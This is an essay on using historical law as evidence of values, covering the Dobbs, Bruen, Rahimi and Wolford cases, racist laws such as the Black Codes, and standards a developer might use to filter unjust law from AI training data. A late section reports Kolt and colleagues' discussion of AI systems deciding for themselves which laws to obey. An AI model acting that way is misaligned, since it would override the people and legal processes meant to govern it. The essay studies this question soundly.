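When the Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), it used nineteenth-century law as evidence. The Constitution doesn't mention abortion, but the Fourteenth Amendment protects "liberty". Under an existing test, this covers an unlisted right only if the right is "deeply rooted in this Nation's history and tradition" and essential to the country's idea of ordered liberty. Writing for the majority, Justice Alito found that in 1868, when the states ratified the amendment, twenty-eight of the thirty-seven states made abortion a crime at every stage of pregnancy.

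The American law professor Aaron Tang disputes the count, arguing that up to twelve of the twenty-eight still allowed abortion before quickening, when a woman first feels the fetus move. That would leave sixteen, or 43% of the states. The laws were also not independent of one another, because doctors had campaigned for them across the country, with the support of the American Medical Association from 1859.

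No state let women vote in 1868. The three dissenting justices made this central to their opinion, writing that the people responsible for the amendment "did not perceive women as equals". An 1868 statute can show what male voters and legislators thought about abortion, but it is much weaker evidence of what women thought, or of what the men would have concluded if they had needed to persuade women. The majority's test has no step that discounts a law because of who was excluded from making it.

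Alito also cited Sir Matthew Hale, the judge behind the English marital rape immunity, who had called the abortion of a "quick" child a great crime. Alito used Hale and other early writers to show that the common law condemned abortion at least after quickening. Critics pointed to the marital rape rule and to the two women Hale sentenced to death for witchcraft in the 1660s. Neither shows that he misreported the law on abortion, and Sir Edward Coke, an earlier judge, had written much the same. But Hale stated the marital rape rule without citing any authority, which is a reason to check his other claims about women before relying on them. Even an accurate report of the law in Hale's time is evidence of what English judges thought, and other people may have thought differently.

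### How and why

The day before it decided *Dobbs*, the Court struck down New York's limits on carrying handguns in public. In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), Justice Clarence Thomas set out a two-step test. A court first asks whether the words of the Second Amendment, which protects the right "to keep and bear Arms", cover what a person wants to do. If they do, the government must show that its restriction fits the country's historical tradition of gun regulation.

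Under *Bruen*, governments usually defend a modern gun law by finding similar old laws. An old law must resemble the modern one in how and why it burdened the right to bear arms. It must also be representative, so courts set aside outliers. In *Bruen*, Justice Thomas gave little weight to laws from the western territories, partly because so few Americans had lived under them.

Lower courts soon struck down laws that had no close historical match. One barred people under domestic-violence restraining orders from having guns. No state in 1791 disarmed men for threatening their wives or girlfriends, which is unsurprising because coverture gave husbands authority over their wives and no woman sat in a legislature. The Supreme Court upheld the modern law by eight votes to one in *United States v. Rahimi* (2024). Chief Justice John Roberts relied on two kinds of old law. Surety laws made people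 suspected of future violence post a bond, and "going armed" laws punished people who terrified others with weapons. He drew from these the principle that the government may disarm someone who poses a clear threat of physical violence. Much as Dworkin would have done, Roberts looked for a principle in the founders' laws instead of treating them as a list of the only laws allowed, and so avoided adopting the founders' neglect of battered women.

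The main difficulty now is deciding how broadly to state a principle. In *Dobbs*, the Court asked whether Americans had historically protected abortion, and a broader question about control over one's own body might have had a different answer. *Reading Laws, Not Minds* (2026) traces the same problem through the gun cases. In *United States v. Hemani* (2026), the Court ruled for a cannabis user charged with having a gun. The government cited old surety laws that extended to common drunkards, and said the laws were meant to prevent harm by people likely to misbehave. The majority thought they mostly protected the community from moral scandal, and both readings are plausible.

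The essay also points out that the Court elsewhere refuses to look for legislators' purposes because hundreds of people vote for a bill for different reasons. It proposes treating a law as a public message and asking what an ordinary person of the time would have thought it was for. Judges would give extra weight to sources the public saw, such as newspapers. This approach suits a search for collective values better than guessing at private motives does, though members of the public may have understood the same law quite differently.

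### The Louisiana statute in *Wolford v. Lopez*

After *Bruen*, Hawaii made it a crime to carry a gun onto private property open to the public, such as a shop or restaurant, without the owner's express permission. Under the ordinary common-law rule, by contrast, anyone may enter an open shop until the owner says otherwise. On 25 June 2026 the Court struck down Hawaii's law 6–3 in *Wolford v. Lopez*.

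Hawaii's most controversial evidence was an 1865 Louisiana statute. The New Republic's *The Supreme Court's Gun Rulings Are Cherry-Picking American History* quotes its ban on carrying firearms "on the premises or plantations of any citizen, without the consent of the owner". The wording applied to everyone, but the statute was part of Louisiana's Black Code, one of the sets of laws that southern states passed after the Civil War to keep newly freed people in conditions close to slavery. In *The Black Codes must not define America's fundamental freedoms*, Patterson, a lawyer who filed a brief against Hawaii, suggests that the statute was apparently meant to stop freed people from hunting for food and so force them back to plantation work. A congressional report of the time similarly concluded that the codes were meant to restore "practical servitude".

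Writing for the majority, Alito gave the statute no weight. According to the summary by the National Association of Attorneys General, he found that it was "neither widespread nor widely accepted", which would have been enough to reject it under *Bruen*. He also called it a "tainted artifact" and wrote that Hawaii's use of it to explain the right to bear arms "cannot be taken seriously". The members of Congress who drafted the Fourteenth Amendment wanted to protect freed people from laws like this one, and he thought their views mattered more than those of Louisiana's legislators.

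Justice Amy Coney Barrett found Louisiana's statute "vile" but avoided deciding whether a racist law can ever be evidence. Law & Crime's *Barrett slams Hawaii for using 'vile laws' to illegally ban public carry* reports her reasoning that even if the statute worked as Hawaii's did, its purpose was to subordinate freed people, and Hawaii did not claim a similar purpose. The comparison therefore failed the "why" part of *Bruen*'s test.

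Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissented. She thought *Bruen* was a mistake, but argued that a court applying it must consider the country's whole history, "warts and all". The Black Codes were detestable, she wrote, but this did not automatically make them irrelevant. She asked whether the Louisiana rule was wrong only because legislators aimed it at Black people, or also because it violated the right to bear arms. If its only fault was whom it targeted, it could still suggest that Americans of the 1860s saw nothing unconstitutional in requiring an owner's consent. She objected that the majority "cannot have it both ways", treating history as decisive while dropping whichever parts it chose without a rule for doing so, but she did not say that courts must accept the Black Codes as models.

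Jackson's further reason, given in a footnote and summarised in her concurrence in another case (2026), was that Black people's experiences should not be "(here again) excluded" from the history that judges consider. If courts discard the Black Codes, they may also overlook the people who lived under them. But courts can consider a statute without counting it in favour of the rule it imposed.

Jackson cited an order by Daniel Sickles, the Union general who set aside South Carolina's Black Code in 1866, to show that the consent rule did not depend on racism. The order said that loyal inhabitants had a right to bear arms, but that this did not authorise anyone to enter another person's premises with arms "against his consent". Jackson read this as requiring the owner's consent. Stephen Halbrook, a lawyer who also filed a brief against Hawaii, objects in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Second Amendment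 Roundup* (2026) that entering against someone's consent means ignoring a refusal, which the ordinary common-law rule already forbade. Halbrook's reading fits the words better, but the order is still a better kind of evidence than the statute because Sickles was trying to protect freed people's rights.

Hawaii also relied on colonial laws. A Pennsylvania act of 1721 made it an offence to carry a gun or hunt on another person's enclosed land without permission, and its preamble referred to "divers Abuses, Damages and Inconveniences". Alito thought such laws were obviously meant to prevent poaching. Justice Elena Kagan, who would have upheld Hawaii's law based on the colonial laws alone, thought they addressed the dangers of armed people on someone else's property. The preamble mentions both guns and hunting, so it doesn't settle the question.

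The Court gave even less weight to Hawaii's own history. King Kamehameha III banned deadly weapons in 1833, and the islands regulated guns strictly as a kingdom, a US territory and a state. Alito answered that the Second Amendment means the same everywhere. Barrett accepted that most Hawaiians might prefer nobody to carry guns in public, but wrote that a majority's opposition to a constitutional right can't justify restricting it. In the punishment cases, by contrast, current legislation helps define the right. The justices mostly did not dispute that Hawaii's law matched local opinion, so a reader who took *Wolford* as a ruling on what Hawaiians value would get their views wrong.

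### Racist laws as evidence

In an essay published before the decision, Patterson argues that a court trying to identify a tradition should look to mainstream law. If a rule in the Black Codes were mainstream, a state could cite ordinary laws that contained it instead. He also thinks a law designed to take a right away from a disfavoured group can't show what the Constitution allows, because it is an example of what the Constitution forbids.

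Neal Katyal, who argued the case for Hawaii, answered that the Reconstruction Congress had implicitly approved the statute, because it readmitted Louisiana to the Union in June 1868 with the law still in force, a few weeks before the states finished ratifying the Fourteenth Amendment. The law professor Josh Blackman doubts this in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Perversity of Citing The Black Codes To Defend Gun-Control Laws*, since nothing shows that Congress reviewed Louisiana's laws line by line. He also quotes Halbrook's finding that a legal database search turned up no court decision on the statute. Katyal had treated the lack of challenges as a sign of acceptance, but if officials seldom enforced the law, there was little to challenge, and many of the people it was meant for had neither money for a lawyer nor a court likely to listen.

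Michael Dorf, a constitutional scholar at Cornell, mostly sides with Jackson in *What Weight, If Any, Should Be Given Racist Laws In A History-and-Tradition Test?* (2026). He thinks the majority treats the Black Codes as vile exceptions in a history that is otherwise a sound guide to rights. But fewer than half of the states had forbidden slavery when the country adopted the Constitution, and some of those were ending it only gradually. Dorf argues that if judges had to discount every law tainted by inequality, they would have no history left to use. He reads Jackson's dissent as a demand that the majority explain how it decides which laws to discount.

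This is a fair demand, but the Louisiana statute is still weak evidence for Hawaii, which needed it to show that Americans thought a consent rule compatible with the right to bear arms. The New York Tribune described the legislature that passed it as almost entirely people "lately in insurrection". Such legislators would probably have passed it whether or not they thought it respected constitutional rights, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. This argument doesn't require a judge to exclude a source for being wicked. The Tribune also called Louisiana's code a system of "serfdom". *Reading Laws, Not Minds* favours newspapers as sources, and on its approach the statute's public message was about race as well as property.

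Lower courts have disagreed about a more common kind of discriminatory law, in which colonial governments and early states disarmed whole groups they distrusted, including Native Americans, enslaved people and Catholics who refused a loyalty oath. In *United States v. Jackson* (2024), a federal appeals court in St. Louis used such laws to help justify the modern ban on gun possession by people convicted of serious crimes. It accepted that some of them would be unconstitutional today, but thought they still showed how people had understood the right. In *Range v. Attorney General* (2024), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia called a similar argument "far too broad" and ruled for a man whose crime was a false statement on a food stamp application.

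The St. Louis court's use of these laws is defensible if it only shows that legislators believed they could disarm people they considered dangerous. The laws are much weaker evidence that anyone reflecting carefully would accept that principle, because the people those legislators considered dangerous included people whose land they were taking and people they enslaved. A court that keeps the principle but changes who it covers has to decide for itself who is dangerous.

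### Whether the filters are consistent

The clearest inconsistency concerns legislators' motives. In *Dobbs*, some historians told the Court that nineteenth-century legislators banned abortion partly because they feared that Catholic immigrants were having more children than Protestant women. Alito replied that the Court had long disfavoured arguments about legislators' motives, and he doubted that hundreds of lawmakers had acted out of hostility to Catholics and women. In *Wolford*, the motives of Louisiana's legislators were a reason to ignore their statute.

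Alito had also changed position before. In *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), the majority described the racist origins of a rule that let Louisiana juries convict without a unanimous verdict. Alito called those origins deplorable but thought they were irrelevant to the constitutional question. Two months later, in *Espinoza v. Montana Department of Revenue*, he relied on the anti-Catholic origins of a ban on state aid to religious schools. He explained that he had lost the argument in *Ramos* and that the same rule should now apply to everyone. That explanation is a good reason for his change in 2020, but it makes his reluctance in *Dobbs* harder to explain.

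*Wolford* differs from *Dobbs* partly because *Bruen* requires judges to ask why a legislature acted, while the test in *Dobbs* does not. The evidence about motive was also stronger in *Wolford*, where even Hawaii's lawyer called the Black Codes shameful, while many legislators who banned abortion sincerely believed they were protecting unborn life. But that difference in evidence is a reason to weigh motives case by case, which Alito had declined to do.

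The Court also doesn't exclude sources just because they are unjust. In *Bruen*, Thomas cited *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), in which Chief Justice Roger Taney warned that if Black people were citizens they could "keep and carry arms wherever they went". Thomas treated this as evidence that citizens had a right to carry guns in public. The inference is reasonable, because Taney was describing a consequence he feared and didn't want to exaggerate Black people's rights. But judges can draw it only if they may learn from an evil decision, so the injustice of a decision can't be a sufficient reason to ignore it.

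The filter against outliers looks more neutral because it only requires counting, but the number needed has varied a great deal. In *Roper*, eighteen of thirty-eight death-penalty states were enough once the Court added the states without a death penalty. In *Rahimi*, the government won even though no founding-era law disarmed the people in question. Counting also doesn't filter out unjust laws that were common. It removes Louisiana's 1865 statute, which few states copied, but not the slave codes that fifteen states had in 1860, or coverture, versions of which had been law in nearly all of them.

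Barrett's approach in *Wolford* comes closest to a filter that judges could apply consistently. The test is whether a law's makers had a reason that people would still accept for the modern rule, not whether the law is too wicked to mention. If the majority had used it in *Dobbs*, the justices would have started with the number of states that banned abortion in 1868, and then would have had to ask how far those laws served to protect fetal life, to protect women from dangerous procedures, and to keep wives at home having children.

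## Where the standard for a filter could come from

Barrett's test in *Wolford* depends on whether people would still accept a lawmaker's reason, so a developer who borrowed it would have to know which reasons people accept. Applying Radbruch's formula or Dworkin's test of justification would require similar knowledge. This invites the objection that filtering is circular, because a developer must already know which laws are unjust to filter them out of the legal record. If she knows that, she seems to already have the values she hoped to learn from it.

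### Whether a filter makes the law redundant

The objection would succeed if a filter needed a separate verdict on every rule, but a filter can be much simpler than the material it sorts. Suppose the developer gives no weight to any rule that makes one person the property of another. This takes a single moral judgement, which almost everyone now shares. She may still not know how much notice a landlord should give a tenant, when a surgeon's mistake becomes negligence, or whether someone who finds a ring in a shop may keep it. Courts have decided thousands of such questions, and she could not have worked out the answers from her view of slavery.

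A few firm judgements can also help the developer decide which parts of the record to trust, just as someone can check a thermometer at known temperatures, in melting ice and boiling water, before relying on it at others. Suppose she has two bodies of law and twenty yes-or-no questions where she is confident of the answer people would endorse after reflection. The first legislature's laws match her answers on 18 questions and the second's on 11. If those rates hold elsewhere, a rule from the first legislature has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1, or 9, and one from the second has a ratio of 0.55/0.45, or about 1.2. If the first legislature adopted a rule on a new question and the second independently rejected it, the combined ratio is about 7.4 in favour of the rule, which raises a 50% prior to 88%.

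The weak point is the assumption that the rates hold for other subjects. A legislature of husbands could legislate well on theft and murder but badly on marriage. Similarly, the Tang Code matched modern intuitions overall but treated killing a slave as a minor offence. The twenty questions therefore need to include subjects on which the lawmakers stood to gain.

The objection is harder to answer when it is applied to the firm judgements themselves. Many South Carolina planters were also confident in their moral views, and the slave code would have passed the test if they had checked it against those views. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has studied this problem in the history of abolition. In *The Social Epistemology of Morality* (2013), she asks how we can know that the rejection of slavery was moral learning "without begging the question in favor of our current beliefs". In *Pragmatism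 and Moral Progress* (2023), she answers that we can evaluate how the change came about. If people changed their norms through a process that reduces bias, or by trying a new arrangement and learning from the results, we have some reason to think the new norms are better.

This still requires a judgement about which processes reduce bias, but people make that judgement about referees and auditors without thinking about slavery. English lawyers had held since at least the early seventeenth century that nobody should be the judge in his own case, and the planters would have known the maxim. A developer could take that maxim from the legal record and use it against the slave codes in the same record.

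### Inclusion

The inclusion standard applies that maxim to lawmaking by weighting each law by how far the people it bound could contest it. The American constitutional scholar John Hart Ely proposed something similar for judges in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980). He thought unelected judges had no special claim to know which values were right, so they should mostly check whether the political process had worked. In his view, the process fails when people in power shut others out to stay there, or when a majority, out of hostility, refuses to give a minority the consideration it gives everyone else.

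The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas proposed a more demanding test in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), by which a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a rational discussion. A filter based on this test has to estimate what people would have agreed to, while one based on Ely's theory can start from facts about who could vote, sue, petition or publish.

Anderson argues that lawmaking tends to go wrong when people can't contest it. In a podcast interview, Examining Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she says that if the powerful can impose rules on people who have little choice, those rules will be "biased very heavily in favor of the powerful". Her example is Condorcet, who opposed slavery but proposed a plan that would have kept many people enslaved for decades, while he wanted women to have equal rights immediately. By his own account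 the law was violating the rights of both groups, so Anderson takes the difference between his proposals as a sign of bias.

Agnes Tam's *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* summarises more of Anderson's evidence. Condorcet imagined that people freed at once would form mobs and take revenge, and that their former masters could teach them to use freedom responsibly. He may have sincerely feared disorder, but he was far from the people he was describing and did not have to answer to them.

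Anderson thinks the main remedy is "contention", by which she means protest and resistance as well as argument. American slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that enslaved people were better off than northern wage workers. Anderson replies in the interview that enslaved people kept escaping north, while free workers did not go south and ask to be enslaved. That pattern would be very unlikely if the slaveholders were right, so it is strong evidence against their claim.

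She also thinks participation affects what people get after a law changes. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) looks at the work arrangements that followed slavery in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, and finds that freed people contested the terms and won more freedom than many white abolitionists' abstract arguments would have given them. Judging by Tam's summary, many white observers took shorter working hours as a sign that freed people couldn't handle freedom. Anderson attributes the shorter hours to freed people recovering from injuries, growing their own food and spending time with their families.

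Some of the best laws in the record also fail the inclusion test. Women could not vote for the legislators who passed the Married Women's Property Acts. The Congress that proposed the Thirteenth Amendment had no Black members, and hardly any of the people the amendment freed could vote for the state legislators who ratified it. A filter based only on who could vote would discount these laws along with the ones they replaced.

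Anderson could answer that people without votes still contested slavery. About 180,000 Black soldiers served in the Union army, many after escaping slavery, and women gathered nearly 400,000 signatures on a petition for the amendment. Tam doubts that a similar answer works for Britain. She argues that the campaign against the slave trade involved "a representation of slaves rather than a contention by slaves", and that white Britons joined it largely out of concern for national honour. Her objection is stronger for the 1807 act against the trade than for abolition in 1833, which followed a huge revolt by enslaved people in Jamaica.

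A better repair is to ask whom a law disadvantaged. The Property Acts took power from husbands at a time when only men could vote. Exclusion is a good reason to distrust a law that benefits voters and harms people who can't vote, but not a law that disadvantages the voters themselves. This version also keeps laws against child labour, which employers disliked and children had no vote on. It would have to deal with Blackstone's claim that coverture benefited wives, though whether it did is at least partly a question of fact.

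A test of fair process still requires some moral judgement. The American law professor Laurence Tribe objected to Ely in 1980 that a theory about fair process can't avoid taking sides on values. Burglars, for example, have little influence over the criminal law, which burdens them for other people's benefit. One reply is that burglars also want the law to protect their own homes, so they can accept the general rule, whereas an enslaved person had no such reason to accept hereditary slavery. This is a good reply, but it relies on what people could reasonably accept, which brings Ely's test closer to Habermas's.

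### Human rights

Human rights documents already list what no law should do. In *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022), Vinodkumar Prabhakaran and colleagues criticize designers for often ignoring the question of whose values to use, or choosing a principle they like. They argue that human rights are a more legitimate basis for alignment across cultures, because people have claimed them in settings as different as Indigenous movements and the Arab Spring. They discuss the objection, common among Marxists and made more recently by the historian Samuel Moyn, that rights do too little about inequality. They accept that respecting human rights would be necessary but not sufficient for ethical AI.

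Other proposals are narrower. Ondrej Bajgar and Jan Horenovsky (2023) would base long-term AI safety on negative rights, which protect people from harms such as killing and enslavement. Iason Gabriel, one of Prabhakaran's co-authors, noted in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that such rights are widely endorsed but limited in scope. Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi (2025) propose AI agents that would refuse to break a treaty that states choose, and states could in principle choose a human rights treaty.

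In Claude's first published constitution, from 2023, Anthropic turned parts of the United Nations' 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights into instructions for comparing answers. One instruction was to choose the response that "most supports and encourages freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Kolt and colleagues point out that the same constitution contained principles based on Apple's terms of service. Anthropic used the declaration to shape a model's answers, not to sort legal texts.

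The Universal Declaration of Human Rights would be fairly easy to use as a filter, at least in clear cases. Article 4 forbids slavery, and Article 16 gives men and women equal rights during marriage. Gabriel warns that human rights mainly govern how states treat individuals, so it is unclear how they apply to an artificial agent. This matters much less for a filter, since most of the laws it has to assess are ways that states treated individuals.

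But the declaration is part of the legal record in a broad sense. Governments adopted it as a resolution in 1948, when most Africans and many Asians lived under colonial rule. Only four African countries belonged to the United Nations. Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands voted for the declaration while they governed colonies whose inhabitants had no vote on it. In 1947 the American Anthropological Association had warned the drafters against stating only the values of Western Europe and America.

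The objection has some force, but the drafters were a more varied group than the voting figures suggest. Hansa Mehta of India got "all men" in Article 1 changed to "all human beings", and P. C. Chang of China and Charles Malik of Lebanon were among the most influential members. Article 2 extends every right to people in territories that do not govern themselves. The colonial powers had little to gain from that clause, and independence movements later cited the declaration against those powers.

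What states did after 1948 is therefore better evidence of shared values than the original vote. Many new states put lists of rights in their constitutions, but not all of them did so independently. Nigeria's list drew on the European Convention on Human Rights, and British officials then used Nigeria's list as a model in other colonies. Counting every copy as a separate endorsement would be a mistake, as it would be with the Indian Penal Code.

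### Direction of change

The standard could also come from looking at which laws people abandoned and did not want back. This approach takes account of why a law changed, whether the change lasted and how many societies made it, which keeping only good law does not.

*The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), by Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, starts from widely accepted cases of moral progress instead of deriving them from a principle. These include the decline of slavery, the growing recognition of women's equal rights and the emergence of international norms against colonialism. Many people with different moral theories can agree on such cases, so the approach partly avoids the circularity objection, though anyone who rejects the cases has little reason to accept what follows from them.

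Buchanan and Russell Powell also distinguish improvements from moral progress in a robust sense, which must involve people's moral capacities. Homicide rates in Europe have fallen about fiftyfold since 1450. On one account, the decline began because rulers suppressed private violence and trade rewarded people for getting along. In 212 the Roman emperor Caracalla extended citizenship to free men throughout the empire, possibly because he wanted more taxpayers and soldiers. Such changes can be welcome without being evidence that anyone's values improved. A filter based on the direction of change should therefore give more weight to a repeal that followed a moral argument than to one that saved money or tidied the statute book.

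The British philosopher Philip Kitcher (2012) describes ethics as tens of thousands of years of "experiments of living", in which societies tried out ways of dealing with the problems of social life. He thinks of progress as getting away from a problem, so he doesn't need to know what a perfect society would look like. A complaint from people whom others have ignored is one sign of a problem. But he recognises that oppressed people may not complain, because they have absorbed their society's views. The women who told Ernestine Rose that they had rights enough may be an example.

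Kitcher has since proposed a detailed method for moral inquiry. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) uses it to examine whether following a good method could itself be moral progress, as well as a means to it. If so, a filter could assess a law by how people reached it, without assessing its content. But if a careful procedure led to the return of slavery, most people would surely doubt the procedure.

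History also contains many reversals. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, Napoleon restored it in 1802, and France abolished it again in 1848. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 but about 1,300 in 1904, after the state adopted a new constitution. For another sixty years, Southern states kept most Black citizens from voting. An observer in 1930 who looked for lasting repudiation could have concluded that Americans had tried Black suffrage and rejected it.

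To explain reversals, Buchanan and Powell describe inclusive morality as a luxury good, which spreads when people are secure and shrinks when they feel threatened. The threat need not be real, since leaders can persuade people that outsiders are dangerous. A Nazi teachers' manual told schools to teach the Golden Rule but make clear it applied only to "racial comrades". This suggests discounting changes that followed a campaign of fear against an excluded group. The white Southerners who pushed Black voters off the rolls ran such campaigns. The correction works, but it relies on the inclusion standard to decide which changes count.

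Even when a change lasts, it may not have been inevitable. Braddock and Rosenberg (2012), in *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?*, doubt that long-term moral progress is likely enough to support Kitcher's claim that ethics can be objective. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, traces the British campaign against the slave trade to the particular circumstances of the American Revolution and its aftermath. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him for its podcast, argues that if abolition had been inevitable, we would expect several persistent movements against slavery to have arisen independently, but there was only one.

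If Brown is right, much of the worldwide ban on slavery spread from Britain through empire and diplomacy, so the laws of nearly two hundred countries don't represent that many independent judgments against it. Haiti is an important exception, because enslaved people there ended slavery through a revolution. Even if abolition was contingent, that doesn't show that people now reject slavery only because Britain did. They have had generations to reconsider, and almost no government has tried to bring it back.

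### Reflective equilibrium

Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their judgements and principles until the two fit, could bring these standards together. They might start with the judgement that a man who earns wages should keep them, and explain it by the principle that adults should control their own earnings. Coverture conflicts with this principle. To limit the principle to men, they would need a reason, such as Blackstone's claim that the law protected wives. That reason fails if wives report that their husbands took their wages and left them with nothing. They would then drop the limit and stop treating coverture as evidence of considered values. They could also apply the principle to cases they had not thought about, such as the rents from a wife's land.

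Reflective equilibrium has the advantage of treating no document or trend as final, so people can revise the Universal Declaration or decide that a popular reform was a mistake. Its main problem is that the result depends on whose judgements it uses. Anderson argued in "Moral Bias and Corrective Practices" (2015) that it did not clearly favour the American abolitionists, because white people on both sides shared authoritarian, biblical and racist premises. A slaveholder could make his views consistent by revising the idea that all people are equal.

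Rawls would have excluded many of the slaveholder's judgements because the slaveholder stood to gain from them. Excluding them helps, but people with no financial interest can also make distorted judgements. *The Effects of Slavery on Enslaved People and Eighteenth-Century Antislavery Arguments* describes how many opponents of slavery tried to refute the claim that Black people were naturally inferior by arguing that slavery had damaged the minds and morals of enslaved people. Some writers then used the same argument against immediate abolition. According to Tam, white allies who offered pity and protection made a related mistake, which Black abolitionists corrected by demanding full legal and political rights instead.

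A modern developer has the same problem. Its staff might reach a consistent set of views that most of the world would reject. Adding professional philosophers would not help much, since they are "demographically pretty unrepresentative of humanity as a whole," as Anderson says in her podcast interview. So reflective equilibrium needs something like the inclusion standard to determine who takes part.

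### How the standards handle three kinds of law

The standards agree about slavery and largely agree about coverture, but they differ over colonial land law.

| Standard | Slave law | Coverture | Colonial land law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Almost no weight: enslaved people had no vote and little access to courts | Little weight, but reforms that cost husbands power keep theirs | Little weight: no Native nation was a party to *Johnson v. M'Intosh* |
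| Human rights | Article 4 of the 1948 declaration forbids slavery | Article 16 requires equal rights in marriage | Unclear in the 1948 declaration; clearer in a 2007 one on Indigenous peoples |
| Direction of change | Strong evidence against it, despite reversals | Strong evidence against it, from reforms over more than a century | Mixed: *Mabo* rejected *terra nullius*, but *Johnson* is still good law |
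| Reflective equilibrium | Little weight, unless slaveholders supply the judgements | Little weight if wives' judgements count equally | Disputed: Indigenous peoples and present landowners may start from different judgements |

The four standards' agreement about slavery is weaker evidence than it seems because they didn't reach it independently. The people who developed them already rejected slavery, and some used abolition as a test case. Colonial land law is a better test because many people who condemn colonialism still live on land that governments acquired under it.

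The 1948 declaration protects everyone from arbitrary loss of property, but it has no rule for deciding who owned land before a colonial government granted titles. In 2007 the General Assembly adopted a declaration that recognises Indigenous peoples' rights to lands they have traditionally owned or occupied. The vote was 144 to 4. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against the declaration, though all four later endorsed it. These countries had more to lose than most from Indigenous land claims. Inclusion gives a reason to discount their original votes, and to treat *Johnson* as suspect even though the Supreme Court hasn't overruled it.

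Inclusion is probably the best standard to start with, because historians can establish most of the facts it requires. It works better for identifying suspect laws than for deciding what should replace them. A law made by a process that excluded people can still contain a rule they would have accepted, such as the rule against murder. To decide what should replace a suspect law, a developer would need some form of reflective equilibrium that included the people affected or their descendants.

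### Wrongs that nobody has noticed

All of this could still leave a developer with the moral blind spots of her own time. The philosopher Evan Williams argues in *The possibility of an ongoing moral catastrophe* (2015) that our society is probably guilty of serious, large-scale wrongdoing without knowing it. One of his arguments is inductive. Most other societies have been guilty of this, and we have no better grounds for confidence than they had. The Romans, for example, thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they still crucified people and kept slaves.

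His other argument is that we could be badly wrong in many different ways. Even if each possible mistake seems unlikely, the chance that we are making at least one may be high. With twenty independent possibilities, each with a 5% chance of being a serious wrong, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. But the possibilities may not be independent. If all twenty depended on a single question, such as how much animals matter, the chance could be as low as 5%.

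*The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe (Summary)* (Linch, 2019) states that Williams's claim assumes moral objectivism (the view that some moral claims are true whatever people think) or something close to it. A developer looking for considered values can use a weaker version, which assumes only that people today would reject some of their own laws if they had better information and thought about them without self-interest.

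Even the weaker version counts against setting a filter to present opinion. A developer who did this in England in 1882 might have removed a husband's control of his wife's property but kept his immunity from prosecution for raping her. A possible modern example is the US Humane Methods of Slaughter Act of 1958, which generally requires slaughterhouses to make livestock insensible to pain before killing them. The Department of Agriculture does not apply it to chickens, which make up the great majority of land animals killed for food in the country. Later generations may condemn the exclusion, but a filter that removed only what most people already condemn would keep it.

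More evidence from the same society doesn't solve the problem, because a shared blind spot affects laws, polls and newspapers alike. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a society has a blind spot about some subject, so that everyone endorses a rule they would reject on reflection. Every source would support the rule if the blind spot existed, so their agreement can't raise anyone's confidence in the rule above 90%.

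Some standards are better than others at finding unnoticed wrongs. Human rights documents mostly list the wrongs their drafters had noticed. The direction of change can't flag a law that people haven't yet repudiated, though a developer might try to extend the trend, as the research project ProgressGym does with historical texts. Inclusion can flag a law before public opinion turns against it, if the law burdens anyone with no means of objecting, such as children or people in other countries. Whether inclusion should cover animals is itself a moral question. Reflective equilibrium can reveal an inconsistency, such as protecting pigs from a painful death but not chickens.

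Williams's argument is a reason to expect that any filter will need changing, but it can't serve as a filter itself because it doesn't identify which laws are wrong. Williams recommends treating intellectual progress as an urgent moral priority, and keeping enough resources and flexibility to change policy quickly once we discover a mistake. For a legal record, this would mean keeping the excluded laws, along with the developer's reasons for excluding them, so that someone with a better standard could sort them again.

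### Systems that choose which laws to follow

Kolt and colleagues face a similar problem in deciding which laws AI systems should obey. They consider slavery and genocide clear cases, but have much more difficulty with laws that reflect or worsen inequalities without being openly immoral. They ask whether a system should uphold tax laws that harm most of the population but nobody has challenged in court, or tax laws that mainly harm a minority too weak to change them through elections. They cite Ely on the second case and worry that AI systems could magnify legal biases as well as reproduce them.

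Kolt and colleagues warn that letting an AI system decide for itself which laws deserve obedience could make the law more ambiguous, undermine its equal application and eventually erode the rule of law. They acknowledge that people already exercise such discretion, as when a prosecutor decides not to bring a case or a court strikes down a statute. They suggest international human rights law as one possible guide when domestic law violates those rights. They don't want perfect obedience either, since civil disobedience is sometimes justified and they think AI systems that never resisted the law could create even harder problems.

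The warning applies less directly to a filter for evidence. Developers can choose the filter before training, publish it and let outsiders criticise it, and the system does not have to decide anything for itself. They can also discount a law as evidence and still train the system to obey it, though in practice it may be hard to keep the law's value as evidence separate from its legal force. If a system learned from a filtered record to treat colonial land law as poor evidence of human values, it might give worse help to a landowner whose title depends on *Johnson v. M'Intosh*. That title is still valid under American law, so developers would need to decide separately how the system should treat it.

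## What a training process could do with unjust law

A developer who has settled on a standard for unjust law still has to apply it to millions of documents. She could remove the ones she judges unjust, give them less weight, label them, or pair them with later criticism. She could also train on everything and correct the model afterwards. Researchers have tried versions of most of these methods, but mainly on toxic web pages or dangerous technical material, so their results are only a rough guide to what would happen with slave codes and coverture.

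### What models pick up from court opinions

In 2019 the American political scientists Douglas Rice, Jesse Rhodes and Tatishe Nteta looked for racial associations in more than six million federal and state court opinions. They used word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. The lists for names common among Black Americans were closer to those for unpleasant words, and the lists for names common among white Americans were closer to those for pleasant words.

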